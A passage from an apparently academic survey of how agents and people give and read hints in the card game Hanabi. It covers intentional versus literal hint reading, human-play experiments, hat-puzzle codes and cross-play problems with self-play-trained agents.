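Foerster and colleagues used a similar filter in their learning agent, but with random samples of possible hands instead of a full list. The agent keeps the samples for which its partner's policy would have produced the observed move. The two players share a policy and know it exactly, so the agent doesn't have to guess how its partner chooses. The researchers measured how well different beliefs predicted the true cards, and found that beliefs that used the partner's choices had about 40% less uncertainty than beliefs based only on literal hints and card counts. They concluded that the agent conveyed roughly 40% of its information through conventions, which a measure of literal content would have missed.

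### The Intentional agent

Eger and colleagues wanted an agent that people could understand, and Osawa's method of listing every hand was too slow for play in real time. Their agent, Intentional, uses the maxims of relation and manner to make a simple prediction of what the partner will do with each hint.

The agent first decides what it wants its partner to do with each card. It wants the partner to play playable cards and discard useless ones. The partner may discard an expendable card and should keep anything else.

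Next, the agent predicts how its partner would respond to each possible hint. It assumes that a hint is about the cards it touches, so the partner will leave the others alone. If a touched card could be playable, given everything the partner has been told, the agent predicts the partner will play it. If the card can't be playable but could be expendable, it predicts a discard. Otherwise it expects the partner to keep the card. At this stage, the agent also rules out any hint that adds nothing to what the partner knows.

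The agent then compares the predictions with its intentions. It rejects a hint if the partner would play a card that should not be played, or discard one that should be played or kept. Each remaining hint scores 3 points for every card the partner would correctly play, 2 for every useless card they would discard and 1 for every expendable card they would discard. The agent gives the hint with the highest total, or discards if no hint scores above zero.

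For Ben's hand of four red cards and the blue 1, with no stacks started, the calculation goes as follows:

| Hint | Predicted response to touched cards | What the agent wants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | Play any of the four | Play none of them | Rejected |
| "Blue" | Play | Play | 3 |
| "1" | Play | Play | 3 |
| "2", "3" or "4" | Discard | May discard | 1 |
| "5" | Keep | Keep | 0 |

The agent rejects only the hint with the highest surprisal. "Blue" and "1" score the same, although a literal receiver would learn that the card is playable only from "1". The published algorithm tries colours first and replaces its choice only if a later hint scores higher, so here it would choose "blue".

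The scoring also gives no credit for correctly predicting that Ben will keep a card, so the agent would never say "5" just to stop him discarding the red 5. That hint can be the best one when only one token is left (see the previous section).

### What happened when the agents played each other

Intentional reads hints literally, even though it chooses its own hints as if its partner will look for the intention behind them. Eger and colleagues also built Full, which chooses hints and discards the same way but interprets hints differently. When Full receives a hint, it runs the prediction step on its own hand and makes the move it would have predicted for a partner. It prefers playing to discarding, and picks the leftmost card if several qualify.

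The researchers ran 10,000 two-player games for each pairing of these two agents and Outer, using the same shuffles every time. They counted the cards played even if the team lost its third life.

| Pairing | Average score | Standard deviation | Does each player read hints as the partner means them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer and Outer | 12.8 | 2.0 | Both do |
| Outer and Intentional | 13.0 | 2.1 | Only Intentional does |
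| Outer and Full | 6.9 | 4.3 | Neither does |
| Intentional and Intentional | 12.6 | 2.6 | Neither does |
| Intentional and Full | 14.6 | 2.7 | Only Full does |
| Full and Full | 17.1 | 2.5 | Both do |

Two Outers both treat hints as plain facts, and they exchange them until one has enough information to identify a playable card. This is slow, but it rarely goes wrong.

Two Intentionals do slightly worse. With a hint like "blue", the giver means for the receiver to play a card, but the receiver waits for proof that the card is playable. Eger and colleagues explain that the game stalls because neither player gets enough information to act. Outer is a somewhat better partner for Intentional because it gives Intentional enough information to play its own cards, even though Outer can't interpret Intentional's hints.

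If Full replaces one of the two Intentionals, one player now acts on "blue" at once, and the average rises by 2.0 points, to 14.6. If Full replaces the other as well, the average rises by another 2.5, to 17.1. Intentional and Full differ only in how they read hints, so the entire 4.5-point gain comes from that difference.

When the partner is Outer, the same change from Intentional to Full lowers the average score from 13.0 to 6.9. Suppose Full holds Ben's four red cards after playing the blue 1 and drawing another unplayable card. If Outer falls back on a random fact and says "red", Full infers that a red card could be a red 1 and plays the leftmost one, the red 2, which loses a life. Intentional would have recorded the colour and waited. Full's own hints don't help much either, because they often leave Outer too uncertain to play.

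Two Intentionals score 5.7 points more than Outer and Full, although the players misread each other in both pairings. Reading too much into a hint can lose lives and end the game early, while reading too little into it wastes time and tokens. Early endings probably also explain why the scores of Outer and Full vary so widely.

Eger and colleagues did not pair Full with an agent that maximises information. The nearest substitute is Outer, whose fallback hints are random. But an information maximiser would very likely cause the same mistakes, because Full plays a touched card whenever it might be playable, and a hint chosen for how much it reveals can easily touch unplayable cards.

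## What happens when people play with agents that hint to inform?

Someone who gets a hint from an unfamiliar partner can note the fact and wait for more, or treat it as advice to act. An agent that hints mainly to inform needs a partner who waits. In 2017 Eger and colleagues tested what people do by having them play two-player Hanabi in a web browser with one of three agents, called Outer, Intentional and Full. Outer notes the hints it gets and waits for more. It also comes closest to following an information rule, because it gives a random new fact when its partner has no playable card to hint at. Intentional and Full hint only to prompt a play or a discard, and Full treats the hints it gets as advice to act.

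### The 2017 experiment

The researchers recruited players through social media, the website BoardGameGeek and a Reddit forum about board games. Each participant played a first game with a randomly chosen agent, without knowing which one it was or how it would behave. To limit the effect of lucky shuffles, the first games used only five deck orders. Participants then rated how much they enjoyed playing with the agent, how good it was at the game and how intentional its play seemed. Afterwards they could play more games, each with a new shuffle and an agent again chosen at random. In total, 224 people finished 1,211 games.

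In the first games, 79 people played with Outer, 73 with Intentional and 72 with Full. The scores included cards played before a team lost its third life. People scored higher with Intentional than with Outer (p < 0.0001) or Full (p = 0.03). The evidence that Full did better than Outer was weaker (p = 0.07). Scores with Full varied a lot. The most common ones were slightly above Intentional's, but many teams did much worse. The choice of agent still affected the score after the researchers controlled for deck order and the players' age and experience.

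These first games are the easiest to interpret, because each person contributed one game and was assigned an agent at random. Over all 1,211 games, Full was clearly ahead of Outer (p < 0.0001) and no longer significantly behind Intentional. The researchers corrected this test for multiple comparisons, but they mention no correction for people who played many games.

As people gained experience, their scores improved slightly with Full and fell with Outer. Eger and colleagues suggest that players learned to expect intentional hints and then met an agent that didn't give them. That is plausible, especially as the agent could change between games, leaving players little chance to adjust to Outer. But the later games came only from people who chose to continue, so the trend may partly reflect differences between those people and the ones who stopped.

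People who thought an agent played intentionally also tended to enjoy playing with it (rank correlation 0.45) and to rate it as more skilled (0.52). These correlations don't show that perceived intention caused the enjoyment, since scoring well may lead players to rate the agent higher in every respect.

The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing people with similar scores. Among those who scored between 13 and 18 points, 10 of the 14 who played with Full rated their enjoyment at 3 or more out of 5, compared with 7 of the 33 who played with Intentional. The difference is large, but the groups are small and the evidence is weak (p = 0.08). Both agents also choose their hints in the same way, so we can learn little about informative hints from comparing them.

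### Whether people take hints literally

The public data from the experiment are more extensive than those in the 2017 paper, with 2,040 games from 228 participants. Fukushima and colleagues replayed all of them in their 2026 study. The numbers of plays and failures that they report are enough to work out how an average game went with each agent:

| Agent | Cards played successfully | Lives lost | Average score if a third lost life means zero |
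|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 8.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Intentional | 14.2 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Full | 13.3 | 2.3 | about 7 |

An average of 2.7 lives lost means that at least seven in ten games with Outer ended with a third failed play. Outer plays a card only when its information guarantees that the card is playable, so the people made nearly all of these errors. Full made more than half of the errors in its games.

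The table below compares people's average scores with those of the literal reader and the reader of intentions in the previous section's simulations. Every card played successfully counts toward the score.

| Agent | With a literal reader (Intentional) | With a reader of intentions (Full) | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 13.0 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| Intentional | 12.6 | 14.6 | 14.2 |
| Full | 14.6 | 17.1 | 13.3 |

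When people played with Outer and Intentional, their scores were closer to those of a partner that reads intentions than to those of a literal reader. Outer scored about four points lower with people than with a literal reader, while Intentional scored higher with people. Self-play would not have revealed this difference, because the two agents score almost the same there, at 12.8 for Outer and 12.6 for Intentional.

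Full did worse with people than with either simulated partner. Both simulated partners choose hints by the same method Full uses to interpret them, while people choose hints in their own ways. In the games with people, 15.4% of Full's plays failed.

Scores are only indirect evidence of how people read hints, because they also depend on the hints people give and on what each player discards. When Outer has no useful move, it discards a random card, while Intentional and Full estimate which card is safest to discard, so some of Outer's low score may come from its discards rather than its hints. The failure rate of the cards people played is a more direct measure of how they read hints.

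### The convention gap

A high failure rate could mean that people misread their partner's hints or that they knowingly took risks. To separate the two, Fukushima and colleagues compare the failures with what the literal content of the hints would predict. For each play $i$, let $\hat p_i$ be the exact probability of failure given the literal hints and the cards in view, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. Over $N$ plays, the convention gap is

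$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\hat p_i-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i.$$

Suppose a player makes ten plays, each with a literal failure probability of 5/8, and only two fail. The predicted failure rate is 62.5% and the actual rate is 20%, so the gap is 42.5 percentage points. A negative gap would mean plays failed more often than predicted.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

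- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choice of move depends on the hidden cards only through the literal result of that move, such as which cards a hint touches.
- The player uses nothing except the cards and moves they have seen in the game.

Under these conditions, every shuffle that fits what the player has seen was equally likely to produce it. Counting those shuffles therefore gives the true chance of failure, whichever cards the player decides to play. If the shuffle is fair and nobody has outside information, a gap between that chance and the actual failure rate that persists over many games must come from the partner's choices.

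The name is slightly misleading, because a gap does not require a shared convention. Plays also fail less often than predicted when a partner just hints at playable cards, as the simulations in the previous section showed. Ben can benefit from such hints even if he doesn't know why Ann chose them. The gap also doesn't measure how much information the partner conveyed, because it cannot be larger than the average predicted failure rate and is zero for a player who plays only cards certain to be playable.

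Fukushima and colleagues calculated the gap for people playing with each other on the website hanab.live, for people playing with the 2017 agents, and for rule-based agents playing together in simulations:

| Who played the cards | Plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI agents | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
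| – with Full | 4,769 | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| – with Intentional | 5,122 | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| – with Outer | 5,581 | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| AI agents with each other | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The agents' gap was near zero mostly because they played cautiously. About 82% of their plays were certain to succeed, compared with 42% in human pairs and 35% among people with AI partners. The near-zero gap is therefore poor evidence that the agents' choices of hint contained no extra information.

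The human pairs are also hard to compare with the people who had AI partners because the two groups used different websites. The community on hanab.live publishes its own conventions, so its players probably rely on conventions more than most. But even pairs of low-scoring players on that site had a gap of 21.1 points, and 12.0% of their plays failed.

The differences among the three AI partners are more informative. People took similar literal risks with all three, but those risks succeeded much less often with Outer. Differences between the players are unlikely to explain this, because the agent was chosen at random for each game.

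### How people misread Outer

The contrast is largest for cards that only one hint had touched. One hint usually gives a card's colour or rank but not both, so the player often has to guess the other. When people played these cards, 13.9% of plays failed with Full, 14.8% with Intentional and 44.7% with Outer. The literal risk was also somewhat higher with Outer, at 55.5% compared with about 46% for the others, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap in failures.

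People seem to have treated Outer's hints as prompts to act. Fukushima and colleagues modelled which card people chose on the turns when they played one, accounting for each card's literal risk, its position and the number of hints that had touched it. Each turn since a card was last hinted lowered the odds of playing it, relative to other cards in the hand, by about a third in games with AI partners and about a quarter in human pairs. This fits Eger and colleagues' expectation that people treat a hint as a call for immediate action.

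People would not have avoided most of their errors with Outer by choosing the card with the lowest literal risk. On the turns when they played a card, the one they chose failed 34.4% of the time, and the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 35.8% of the time. They therefore gained almost nothing by accepting seven points more literal risk than they had to. With Full, the card people chose failed 14.4% of the time, and the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 22.5% of the time. In human pairs, the figures were 5.3% and 15.6%.

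People's main mistake with Outer was playing too soon, whichever card they picked. Someone who took its hints literally would have waited until a card was certain to be playable, as two Outers do in self-play.

People could also read too much into the absence of a hint. When they played a card that no hint had touched, it failed 84.3% of the time with AI partners, compared with a literal prediction of 72.2%. In human pairs, such plays failed only 22.3% of the time, compared with a prediction of 68.5%. Experienced pairs can tell each other something about one card by hinting at another or by choosing not to hint. The three agents don't do this. They also tend to hint at playable cards, so a card they leave untouched is less likely to be playable than the literal information about it suggests. But people made this error with all three agents, so it doesn't explain why they did worst with Outer.

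One reason for caution is that two participants made 53% of the human plays in the games with AI partners. Half of the participants played no more than two games. Without those two players, the failure rate was still 19 points lower with Full and 17 points lower with Intentional than with Outer.

The pattern also holds within individuals. Among people who played at least three games with both agents being compared, all 22 had a larger gap with Full than with Outer, and 20 of 21 had a larger gap with Intentional than with Outer. These data don't show whether Full or Intentional produces the larger gap, because the answer changes when every participant counts equally.

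It is less clear how far the results apply to other people. Of the participants in the 2017 study who said whether they were gamers, 152 said they were and 14 said they were not. Most said they played board or card games very often. Hobbyists may be quicker to look for a hidden meaning in a hint, since many have played with partners who intended one. Beginners might take hints more literally, or they might look for implied meanings as they do in ordinary conversation and make the same mistakes.

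### What was in the hints

Fukushima and colleagues also measured 20,088 hints that the agents gave to people.

| | Outer | Intentional | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards touched per hint | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Candidates eliminated, whole hand | 39.0% | 36.2% | 36.5% |
| Candidates eliminated, touched cards only | 68.4% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Touched cards that were playable | 43.5% | 59.3% | 57.4% |
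| Failure rate if the person played a card next | 30.8% | 8.3% | 7.6% |

Outer's hints were the most informative by the first two measures, but when people responded by playing a card, they failed about four times as often. Multiplying the number of cards touched by the share that were playable gives an average of 0.77 playable and 1.01 unplayable cards per hint for Outer, compared with 0.90 and 0.62 for Intentional and 0.87 and 0.65 for Full. The extra cards Outer touched were therefore all ones its partner could not yet play.

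The third measure, which ignores the untouched cards, gives the opposite ranking. It gives a low score to hints that repeat known facts about some of the touched cards. Outer's hints can do this, because Outer checks only that a hint adds something about one of those cards. So even in this experiment, whether Outer's hints count as the most informative depends on the measure.

Outer's additional failures more likely came from how it selects hints than from the additional information. Intentional and Full reject a hint if they predict that it would lead to a wrong play, and Outer makes no such check. Outer's lead in information over the whole hand was less than three percentage points, which is too small to account for a fourfold difference in failures. That lead also did not make up for the missing check.

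The 2017 games also don't show how people would fare with an agent that always maximises information, because none of the agents did so. Outer hints about playable cards first and never compares how much different hints convey. If a player holds the red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5 and blue 1 at the start of a game, an agent that maximises surprisal says "red", and a person may well play one of the four unplayable red cards. Outer says "blue" or "1", either of which points to the playable card, and might say "red" only after the blue 1 has gone. A strict maximiser could therefore be worse than Outer for a partner who treats every hint as a prompt to play, at least in hands like this one. But it could also supply facts faster than Outer's random fallback, which would help a partner who waits for certainty.

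A reanalysis of recorded games also can't isolate the effect of the hint rule. The random draw makes the comparison between whole agents fair, but the agents differ in their discards as well as their hints, and the failure rates in the last row of the table cover only the turns on which people decided to play a card. A cleaner experiment would keep one agent's plays and discards fixed and change only how it chooses hints. Researchers could also tell half of the participants that the agent's hints are plain facts, to see whether they then wait. *Operationalizing Intentionality to Play Hanabi With Human Players* reports a second experiment with people, but it concerned how agents should interpret the information they receive.

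### An entropy-based partner

The most direct comparison is in *Implicit communication of actionable information in human-AI teams* (2019), by Claire Liang, Julia Proft, Erik Andersen and Ross Knepper. One of their agents used implicature, Grice's term for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning, and the baseline agent was based on entropy, which makes it much closer to an information rule than Outer is. According to the summary by Fukushima and colleagues, 246 people completed a survey, and 41% of those paired with the implicature agent judged their teammate to be human, compared with 24% of those paired with the baseline.

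That 17-point difference is probably not due to chance, because its standard error would be about six points if about half of the participants had each agent. The implications for hinting are less certain. The result measures how human a partner seemed, not how many points the team scored or how often people misread a hint, and a partner could seem mechanical and still be useful. If the two agents also differed in how they interpreted people's hints, as Intentional and Full do, some of the difference would come from that.

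Even so, the result agrees with the ratings from 2017, in which people preferred agents that seemed to play with intention. People might not prefer a partner just because it helps them score more. Fukushima and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people preferred rule-based agents to learning agents even though the scores were similar. Task performance may only weakly predict which AI teammates people like, and measures based on information theory and game theory may predict this better. That doesn't necessarily mean people would prefer hints with more bits, because information theory can also measure how predictable an agent's moves are, and a person might value a predictable partner more than an informative one.

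## How much more can a hint carry when partners share a code?

An agent that follows an information rule treats each hint's meaning as fixed and looks for the best hint. Players who can talk before the game can instead agree on what every hint will mean. The agreed meaning need not relate to the cards the hint touches, and several players can learn what to do from a single hint. The idea comes from puzzles about hats.

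### The hat puzzle

*How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox and colleagues, 2015) describes a version of the hat-guessing puzzle in which five players each get a red or a blue hat at random. Each player sees every hat but their own. They take turns guessing their own colours aloud, and want as many correct guesses as possible. Guessing at random gets 2.5 right on average.

They can do much better if they agree that the first person will say "blue" on seeing an odd number of blue hats, and "red" otherwise. Suppose she says "blue", and the second person sees two blue hats on the remaining three people. The first person must have seen an odd number, so his own hat is blue. The others can work out their colours in the same way. The first person is still right only half the time, so the group averages 4.5 correct answers. No plan can beat this, because she has no information about her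 own hat.

The same trick works with any number of colours $q$. Number the colours from 0 to $q-1$, and let $c_i$ be the colour of person $i$'s hat. The first person announces the sum of the hats she can see, modulo $q$ (the remainder after dividing by $q$), and each of the others subtracts the hats that they can see:

$$g=\sum_{j\neq1}c_j \bmod q,\qquad c_i=g-\sum_{j\neq1,i}c_j \bmod q.$$

*Yet Another Hat Game* (2010) gives the same solution for people standing in a line who can see only the hats in front of them. They can work out the hats behind them from the guesses they have already heard.

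### One hint for four players

Cox and colleagues apply this to five-player Hanabi by treating each hand of four cards as a hat with one of eight colours. The "colour" is an instruction, and the type and recipient of the hint announce the sum:

| Number | Instruction | Hint that announces this number |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | Play card 1, 2, 3, 4 | Any rank, to the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th player after the giver |
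| 4, 5, 6, 7 | Discard card 1, 2, 3, 4 | Any colour, to the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th player after the giver |

A fixed list of priorities determines the instruction for each hand. A playable 5 comes first, then the playable card with the lowest rank. If nothing is playable, the player should discard a useless card or, failing that, the highest-ranked card that the team can do without. If there is no such card, the instruction is to discard card 1.

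Suppose the red and blue stacks stand at 1, the yellow stack at 2, and the other two are empty. Ann is about to give a hint, and Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve play after her in that order. She adds their numbers and gets $2+4+0+7=13$, which is 5 modulo 8. To announce a 5, she must give Cal a colour hint.

| Player | Cards 1 to 4 | Instruction | Number | Sum of the other three | 5 minus that sum, modulo 8 |
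|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | green 4, white 3, red 2, blue 5 | Play card 3 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Cal | red 1, green 3, white 5, yellow 4 | Discard card 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Dee | green 1, blue 3, white 4, red 4 | Play card 1 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Eve | white 2, blue 4, red 5, yellow 1 | Discard card 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Ann can name any colour in Cal's hand. Suppose she says "white", which touches the white 5. Each player subtracts the numbers of the three hands they can see to work out their own instruction.

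If Ann has just spent the last token, Ben plays the red 2, Cal discards the useless red 1 and regains a token, and Dee plays the green 1. Eve also has a safe discard, but she gives a hint instead, because the strategy requires a player with no card to play to give a hint if a token is available. Ann's hint has led to two points, and Cal's discard has replaced the token she spent.

Taken literally, "white" would have achieved very little. Its surprisal for Cal is 3.2 bits, ignoring the cards she can see, but she can't use a white 5 for a long time. Ben, Dee and Eve learn nothing from it about their own hands. Under the code, the same hint gives each of the four players one of eight instructions. If the instructions are equally likely, that is 3 bits each, or 12 bits in all.

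A hint that is one of eight possible messages can carry only 3 bits, but it delivers 12 in total because all four players combine the same 3 bits with different knowledge. Ben already knows three of the four numbers in the sum, so he can work out the fourth. Somebody who could see none of the hands would learn only the sum, and nothing about any single hand.

The strategy's one obvious weakness is that if Ben and Dee both held a red 2, Ann's hint would lead both to play it, and Dee's would fail. Players therefore ignore an instruction to play if two cards have been played since the hint, or if one has and the team has already made two errors. In simulations, teams often made two errors but never a third.

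### Telling players what they hold

Cox and colleagues also designed an "information strategy", in which each partner's number describes a card instead of recommending a move. The card is the one in that partner's hand that is most likely to be playable according to public information. The players divide its possible identities into eight groups, and the number identifies the group that contains the true one.

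Their example is a card with 16 candidates when every stack stands at 1. The strategy puts the three useless 1s in one group, gives six candidates a group each, and puts the remaining seven together. If the candidates are equally likely, this conveys 2.5 bits, while eight groups of two would convey the maximum of 3. But the uneven groups identify the card in 6 cases out of 16 and show that it is useless in another 3, while a single hint using groups of two could never identify it. Three of the six candidates with their own group are 2s that the player could play at once. The designers could choose what every hint meant, and they still gave up some information to make the rest more useful.

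Cox and colleagues simulated a million games with each strategy, and a million more in which players cheated by looking at their own cards. A game scored zero if the players made a third error.

| Strategy | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 23.00 | 16% |
| Information about cards | 24.68 | 76% |
| Players look at their own cards | 24.87 | 91% |

The information strategy never makes an error and scores within 0.2 points of cheating, but it needs a lot of bookkeeping. Cox and colleagues thought that people could learn the recommendation strategy with a little practice, but that the information strategy would be hard to use without a computer.

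### More messages per hint

The code uses only two messages per partner, "a colour" and "a rank", because those are always available. If it also used the particular colour or rank, Ann might have to name blue to a player with no blue cards, which most versions of the rules forbid. In the talk *Hanabi: Playing Near-Optimally or Learning by Reinforcement?*, Bouzy (2017) dropped that restriction, which gives ten messages per partner. According to Goodman, the game's designer said in 2010 that he had not meant to forbid hints that touch no cards, although an official rulebook forbade them by 2014.

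With four players there are 30 messages, enough to cover all 25 identities. Each hint can then tell every partner exactly what one of their cards is. Bouzy compared two codes of this kind with two simpler types of player. "Certainty" players act only on cards whose colour and rank they both know, and "confidence" players assume that a hinted card is playable unless they can prove otherwise. The averages below come from 10,000 games each, with the usual hand sizes:

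| Players | Certainty | Confidence | Code for moves | Code for identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1 | 15.8 | 17.8 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 23.8 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 14.7 | 19.7 | 23.5 | 24.6 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 19.2 | 22.6 | 24.7 |

The code for identities does badly in small teams, where there are fewer than 25 messages. With five players it has 40 messages instead of the eight in the information strategy of Cox and colleagues, but it scores no better on average because that strategy left little room for improvement. Adding a search one move ahead raised the five-player average to 24.92 over 100 games, 92 of them perfect.

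Jeff Wu, a programmer, found a way to send more messages within the rules. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi*, a blog post about Wu's program, explains that a player can always give each partner at least three kinds of hint: a colour that touches the partner's leftmost card, a rank that touches it, or a hint that misses it. The third is always possible because no identity has more than three copies, so the four or five cards in a hand can't all be identical. If public information shows that the hand contains both a colour and a rank different from the leftmost card's, the hints that miss that card can be split into colour hints and rank hints, which makes four messages.

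The program uses these messages to answer a list of questions for each partner. The first questions are whether particular cards are playable, and the program skips them if the partner already knows of a playable card. The next questions are about what a card is, and the program groups the possible answers if there are too many to distinguish. According to its documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *Simulations of Hanabi strategies*, the program held the record from March 2016 until December 2019, when researchers at Facebook combined the same idea with search.

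### Why two players gain less

With $n$ players and three messages per partner, each of the $n-1$ listeners gets up to $\log_2(3(n-1))$ bits from a hint. The table lists these figures alongside the average scores of Wu's program over 20,000 games.

| Players | Messages | Bits per listener | Bits over all listeners | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 22.52 | 13% |
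| 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 24.79 | 84% |
| 4 | 9 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 24.94 | 95% |
| 5 | 12 | 3.6 | 14.3 | 24.92 | 94% |

With two players, the sum has only one term, so the giver can't inform several partners with one hint. The team has slightly more hints per card than a larger team, but far too few to make up for this. Two-player teams score 2.3 points less than players who look at their own cards, while teams of four or five score only 0.04 points less.

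### What happens to an outsider

Someone who doesn't know the code gets little from its hints and may be badly misled. If Cal takes "white" literally, she learns the colour of one card and misses the advice to discard her red 1. If she assumes a hinted card is meant to be played immediately, she plays the white 5, and the team loses a life and the only copy of that card.

An outsider's own hints can do even more damage. Suppose Ann doesn't know the code and spends the last token telling Dee that her first card is a 1, hoping that she will play it. To the others, a rank hint to the third player after Ann announces a 2 instead of the correct 5. Everyone's number is then off by the same amount, so all four instructions are wrong:

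| Player | Correct instruction | What the player works out |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | Play the red 2 | Discard the blue 5 |
| Cal | Discard the red 1 | Play the green 3 |
| Dee | Play the green 1 | Discard the blue 3 |
| Eve | Discard the yellow 1 | Discard the white 2 |

Ben throws away the only blue 5, and Cal loses a life. Ann's hint was true and pointed to a playable card. It would have worked well with a partner who took it literally.

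Programs can also fail when they rely on simpler agreements. Bard and colleagues tried to pair a learning agent with SmartBot, a rule-based program that assumes its partners follow the same rules. SmartBot crashed whenever the learning agent made a move that those rules excluded, and simple fixes only produced scores of zero. Bard and colleagues didn't test the hat-code programs with strangers, but they expected equally bad results.

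### Codes that nobody designed

Agents trained in self-play develop private codes that nobody designed. Training rewards whatever raises the score when an agent plays with a copy of itself, and the copy always uses the same code. Bard and colleagues found one agent whose colour hints signalled that the partner could probably discard their fourth card. Another agent, trained the same way, used the choice of colour to show which card to play.

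If each of the five colours stands for a different card position, there are $5!=120$ equally good versions of the second code. Nothing makes two separate training runs settle on the same one. In their 2020 Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues describe an agent that named a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card. A separately trained agent took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

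Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers look alike and are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 point with their copies, but two separately trained agents match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do far better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that strangers can single out.

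Other-Play, their remedy, is a change to self-play training. In each practice game, every agent sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so that one agent's red may be the other's blue. If $\phi$ is a relabelling and $\phi(\pi)$ is the strategy $\pi$ with its colours swapped accordingly, training looks for the strategy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi,\phi(\pi))\big]$$

instead of the self-play score $J(\pi,\pi)$. A code in which red means "play card 1" now fails in training, as it would with a stranger.

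The researchers added Other-Play to SAD, then the best learning method for Hanabi, with and without an extra training task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable. They trained 12 agents for each version and paired them in two-player games.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
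| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical, so you can't tell from them that plain SAD will fail with a stranger. The prediction task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on the literal information in hints.

They also asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a SAD agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the SAD agent, counting cards played before a third lost life. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. This is good evidence that it was the better partner for these players, though they still lost all three lives in 45% of their games with it.

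Relabelling colours removes only codes that depend on which colour a player names. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which survives any relabelling. The recommendation strategy of Cox and colleagues would survive too, since it uses only the difference between colour hints and rank hints. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) later tested larger teams and reports that Other-Play agents for three to five players scored high in self-play but poorly in cross-play.

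A simpler remedy has since worked better, at least among agents trained the same way. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) shows that rewarding agents for more randomness in their moves during training makes agents from separate runs much more compatible. Chirra and colleagues tested such agents in two-player games, where they scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 in cross-play, while agents with the standard amount of randomness scored 24.53 and 15.63. But the more compatible agents averaged only 4.41 with a program that follows human-written conventions, because the code that their separate training runs had nearly agreed on didn't match those conventions.

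### Learning to use a hat code

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a shared code into the training in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*. In their method, the Implicit Channel Protocol, an agent decides on each turn whether to make an ordinary move or send a message. All the agents know a fixed mapping that turns each message into a hint and back, so they never have to guess what a hint means. They learn what to send and how to respond.

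For their best Hanabi result, the researchers first let agents learn what to tell each other over a direct channel that the game lacks. They then replaced the channel with hints, using the hat puzzle's sum to combine the messages for all the partners, and trained the agents further. In four-player games, the agents averaged 24.91 points and got a perfect score 91% of the time, compared with 23.81 and 41% for SAD.

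This was the best of several training runs, and Wu's hand-written program does slightly better with four players. The researchers also tested a version of SAD without the usual limits on which hints are legal, so their own agents may have been able to send extra messages too. Because the mapping was built in, the result shows that agents can learn what to put into a hat code, but not that they can discover one.

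The method also helped in Guessing Numbers, a game in which each of three agents must guess a digit that only the others can see. A hint reveals whether one segment of the digit is lit on a seven-segment display, like a calculator's. Agents with the protocol needed 8.6 turns on average, three of them for the guesses, while agents trained without it needed about 12.4, so the protocol saved roughly four hints in nine.

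A hint's literal content still mattered under the protocol. When Wang and colleagues shuffled which hint stood for which message in Hanabi and retrained only the agents' moves, some mappings scored higher than others. Every mapping carried the same messages but used hints that touched different cards to send them. A good code can therefore use both a hint's literal content and its agreed meaning.

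Conveying more information raises scores when the giver and receiver share a code. In Bouzy's five-player games, players whose every hint identified a card for each partner averaged 24.7 points, compared with 14.4 for players who waited for complete literal information. An agent that ranks hints by their literal content would never find these gains.

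## How do recent AI partners choose hints, and do they work with strangers?

An agent can predict what its partner will do after each possible hint and give the hint with the best expected result, rather than the one that conveys the most information. Eger and colleagues' Intentional agent did this with a fixed guess about how people respond to hints. Other systems have based their predictions on copies of the partner, self-play, records of human games or written conventions. How well these agents play with a stranger depends largely on how accurately they predict what that stranger will do.

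### Searching with a copy of the partner

The search agent that Walton-Rivers and colleagues built in 2017 used a copy of each partner's strategy to choose that partner's moves in its simulations. The copies had different random seeds from the real partners, so the agent knew its partners' rules but not how their random choices would turn out.

The copies helped most with a deliberately flawed partner, which hinted at random and played any card that was at least 25% likely to be playable. An unknown card has about a 30% chance of being playable at the start of the game, so this partner would play one on its first turn unless a hint changed the odds. The search agent averaged 4.82 points with such partners, compared with 3.26 for the next best agent, IGGI, and 1.80 for the same kind of search without the copies.

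Even with an exact model of its partner, the search agent scored lower than IGGI in two-player games, averaging 8.36 points to IGGI's 11.76 across all the partners. The search agent simulated its own future turns with random moves, which made up half of each simulation when there were two players.

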